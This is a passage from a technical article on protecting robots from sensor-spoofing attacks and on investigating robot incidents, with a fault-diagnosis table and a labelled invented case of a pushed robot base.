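In a second round of training, the network faces a program that learns to attack it. The falsified readings could take too many forms for the network to train on them all, so SpecGuard first replaces the attacked sensor's data with an estimate based on states recorded before the attack. This technique comes from *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents DeLorean, a system that identifies the attacked sensors before recovering.

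In simulation, SpecGuard recovered 92.1% of vehicles from sudden attacks and 90.4% from gradual ones, where recovery means finishing the mission within 5 m of the last waypoint without crashing or stalling. None of SpecGuard's failures under sudden attack ended in a collision. In the same tests, Choi and colleagues' method recovered 35% of vehicles from gradual attacks. DeLorean recovered about 46% from sudden attacks, compared with the 93% success rate reported in its own paper.

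These comparisons are harsh on the older methods, because Choi and colleagues wanted to keep a vehicle stable long enough to land or call a person, while the SpecGuard tests required a complete mission of one to five minutes. The gap mainly shows that a method built for a ten-second emergency shouldn't be used to fly the rest of the route.

There is less evidence from real vehicles. SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, adding about 15% to the drone's processor load and 14% to the rover's. Even the rover's 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. SpecGuard also needs a separate detector to activate it and a separate program to identify the attacked sensor, so mistakes by either can undermine it. It is designed for attacks on one sensor at a time, and when Dash and colleagues attacked GPS and gyroscope together, it failed to prevent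 rule violations in 24% of cases.

The example robot has little use for either method beyond the fraction of a second it takes to brake. If the shoulder encoder fails a check during a controlled stop, a model's estimate of the angle is good enough to finish the stop. A balancing humanoid would benefit far more, but neither study tested one.

### Finding the cause

Once the robot is safe, the investigation can follow the same order every time.

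1. Preserve the record. Before anyone restarts the robot, save the video buffer, copy the logs to another computer and store their hashes. Photograph the arm and measure the hand's position from two fixed points in the room, because that evidence disappears when the arm moves. If an intruder is possible, disconnect the network but leave the main computer on, since its memory may hold programs that never touched the disk.
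2. Align the clocks. Pick an event that several recordings share, such as the moment the brakes close, when the motor current falls and the arm halts in the video. Use a second event some minutes earlier as well. If the offset between two clocks is 20 ms at one event and 32 ms at the other, the clocks run at different rates and a single correction won't do.
3. Find the first break in the chain from intended to measured position. Look for the earliest signal that departs from normal, which is often not the largest. A torque peak may be only the result of a small position error 200 ms before.
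4. List the rival explanations, and write down for each one something it predicts that the others don't.
5. Test them by replay. Run the stored images, joint readings and random numbers through the approved model and compare the result with the recorded chunk. Then run the chunk through the trajectory controller, and the commands through the physical model. Change one input at a time, for example by masking the reflection in the image.

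An investigator comparing signals recorded at different rates should mark which values were measured and which were filled in. To build their model, Choi and colleagues combined drone data logged at 10 to 400 Hz and fitted smooth curves through the slower signals to fill in the missing points. That works for learning how a drone normally flies, but in an accident investigation, a smooth curve through 10 Hz samples can hide a 20 ms spike or show a gentle movement across a gap where none occurred.

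Replay needs its own baseline, because the same network can give slightly different numbers on different graphics cards. Replaying a few chunks from normal runs shows how large those differences are. Replay also can't reproduce causes outside the computers, such as a slippery cup.

The table below gives starting points for step 4, and several patterns have more than one likely cause.

| Pattern in the record | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
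|---|---|---|
| Command normal, movement wrong, current high | Contact, or a stiff gearbox | Repeat the movement in free space |
| Command normal, no movement, current near zero | Lost motor power, or a failed motor drive | Supply voltage and the drive's error log |
| Command normal, motor turns, joint doesn't | Slipping gear, or a failed joint encoder | A camera's view of the joint |
| Command and encoder agree, camera disagrees | Encoder drift, a false encoder signal, or a moved camera | A second camera, then the network record |
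| Command wrong, matches the VLA's chunk | Policy error, altered model, or a bad input image | Model hash, then replay |
| Command wrong, no matching chunk | Injected command, or an operator's takeover | Publisher list and operator log |
| Command changes between sending and receipt | Tampering on the network, or a corrupted message | Signatures and message numbers |
| Movement jerky, every target reasonable | Late control cycles, or a poor join between chunks | Cycle times at each jerk |
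| All signals drop to zero together | Power failure, or a failed recorder | A recorder with its own supply |
| Every joint follows its command, hand in the wrong place | The base moved, or the target did | Gyroscope and the background in the images |

### An arm that swings wide

In this invented incident, the example robot is parked with its wheels braked and reaching for a cup. A program that tracks the hand and the cup in camera images raises an alarm at 10.60 s because the hand is 10 cm to one side of its path. The arm holds position, an operator saves the record, and the investigator extracts these lines for the shoulder, which turns about a vertical axis.

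| Time (s) | Chunk target (rad) | Received (rad) | Measured (rad) | Estimated outside torque (N·m) | Wheel speed | Heading change from gyroscope (rad) | Hand off its path (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| 10.20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.394 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 10.30 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.444 | −2.6 | 0 | 0.040 | 2.9 |
| 10.40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | +2.1 | 0 | 0.085 | 7.1 |
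| 10.50 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.552 | +2.6 | 0 | 0.115 | 9.5 |
| 10.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.602 | +2.6 | 0 | 0.125 | 10.3 |

The investigator checks for a joint fault because the outside torque is unusual, though it stays below the 4 N·m alarm threshold. A worn gearbox would resist the direction of travel, but this torque changes sign while the shoulder keeps turning the same way. The measured angle stays within 0.006 radian of its target, which accounts for at most 5 mm of error at the hand. The encoder could still have drifted, so the investigator checks the head camera, which is fixed to the base. The camera shows the wrist marker within 3 mm of the position calculated from the joint angles, which rules out an encoder error of 10 cm at the hand.

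The investigator next checks for a policy error. The model file's hash matches the approved one, and replaying the image from 10.00 s reproduces the recorded chunk. This proves only that the model produced the chunk, so the investigator also compares the chunk with the scene in that image. The chunk's path ends 1 cm from where the cup stands, which means the VLA aimed correctly.

The targets that the joint controller received match the chunk, whereas an injected command would have caused a mismatch. The controller logged those targets itself, so a command forged on the network would appear in its log. The chunk topic had one publisher, the message numbers have no gaps, and nobody took manual control. Nobody sent a command to the wheels, which stayed still.

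The remaining column, from the gyroscope, shows that the base turned by 0.125 radian in half a second with its wheels braked, which accounts for the 10 cm miss. The background in the head camera's images turns by the same angle, about 7 degrees, so a gyroscope error is unlikely. The turn also explains the torque, because the arm's inertia held the arm back as the base sped up and carried it forward as the base slowed. In a simulation of the reach, the hand gets to the cup without the recorded turn and ends 10 cm wide when the investigator adds it.

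The shoulder was turning at a steady speed, so the arm can't have twisted the base, and something outside must have pushed it. An investigator can't tell from the log what it was, but a worker remembers backing a trolley into the robot on the side that the safety scanner doesn't cover. The fix is to widen the scanner's field and add a check that raises an alarm if a parked base turns faster than 0.05 radian per second. For this push, the new check would have reacted after 25 ms instead of 500 ms.

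Winfield, Webb and colleagues investigated a staged exoskeleton accident in which the log showed that the power had failed. Without the muscle-sensor readings, they could not tell whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The gyroscope readings were similarly necessary in the invented incident. If the robot had logged only its joints, the investigator would have ruled out the encoder, the policy and the network, but would have had no evidence that the base had moved.
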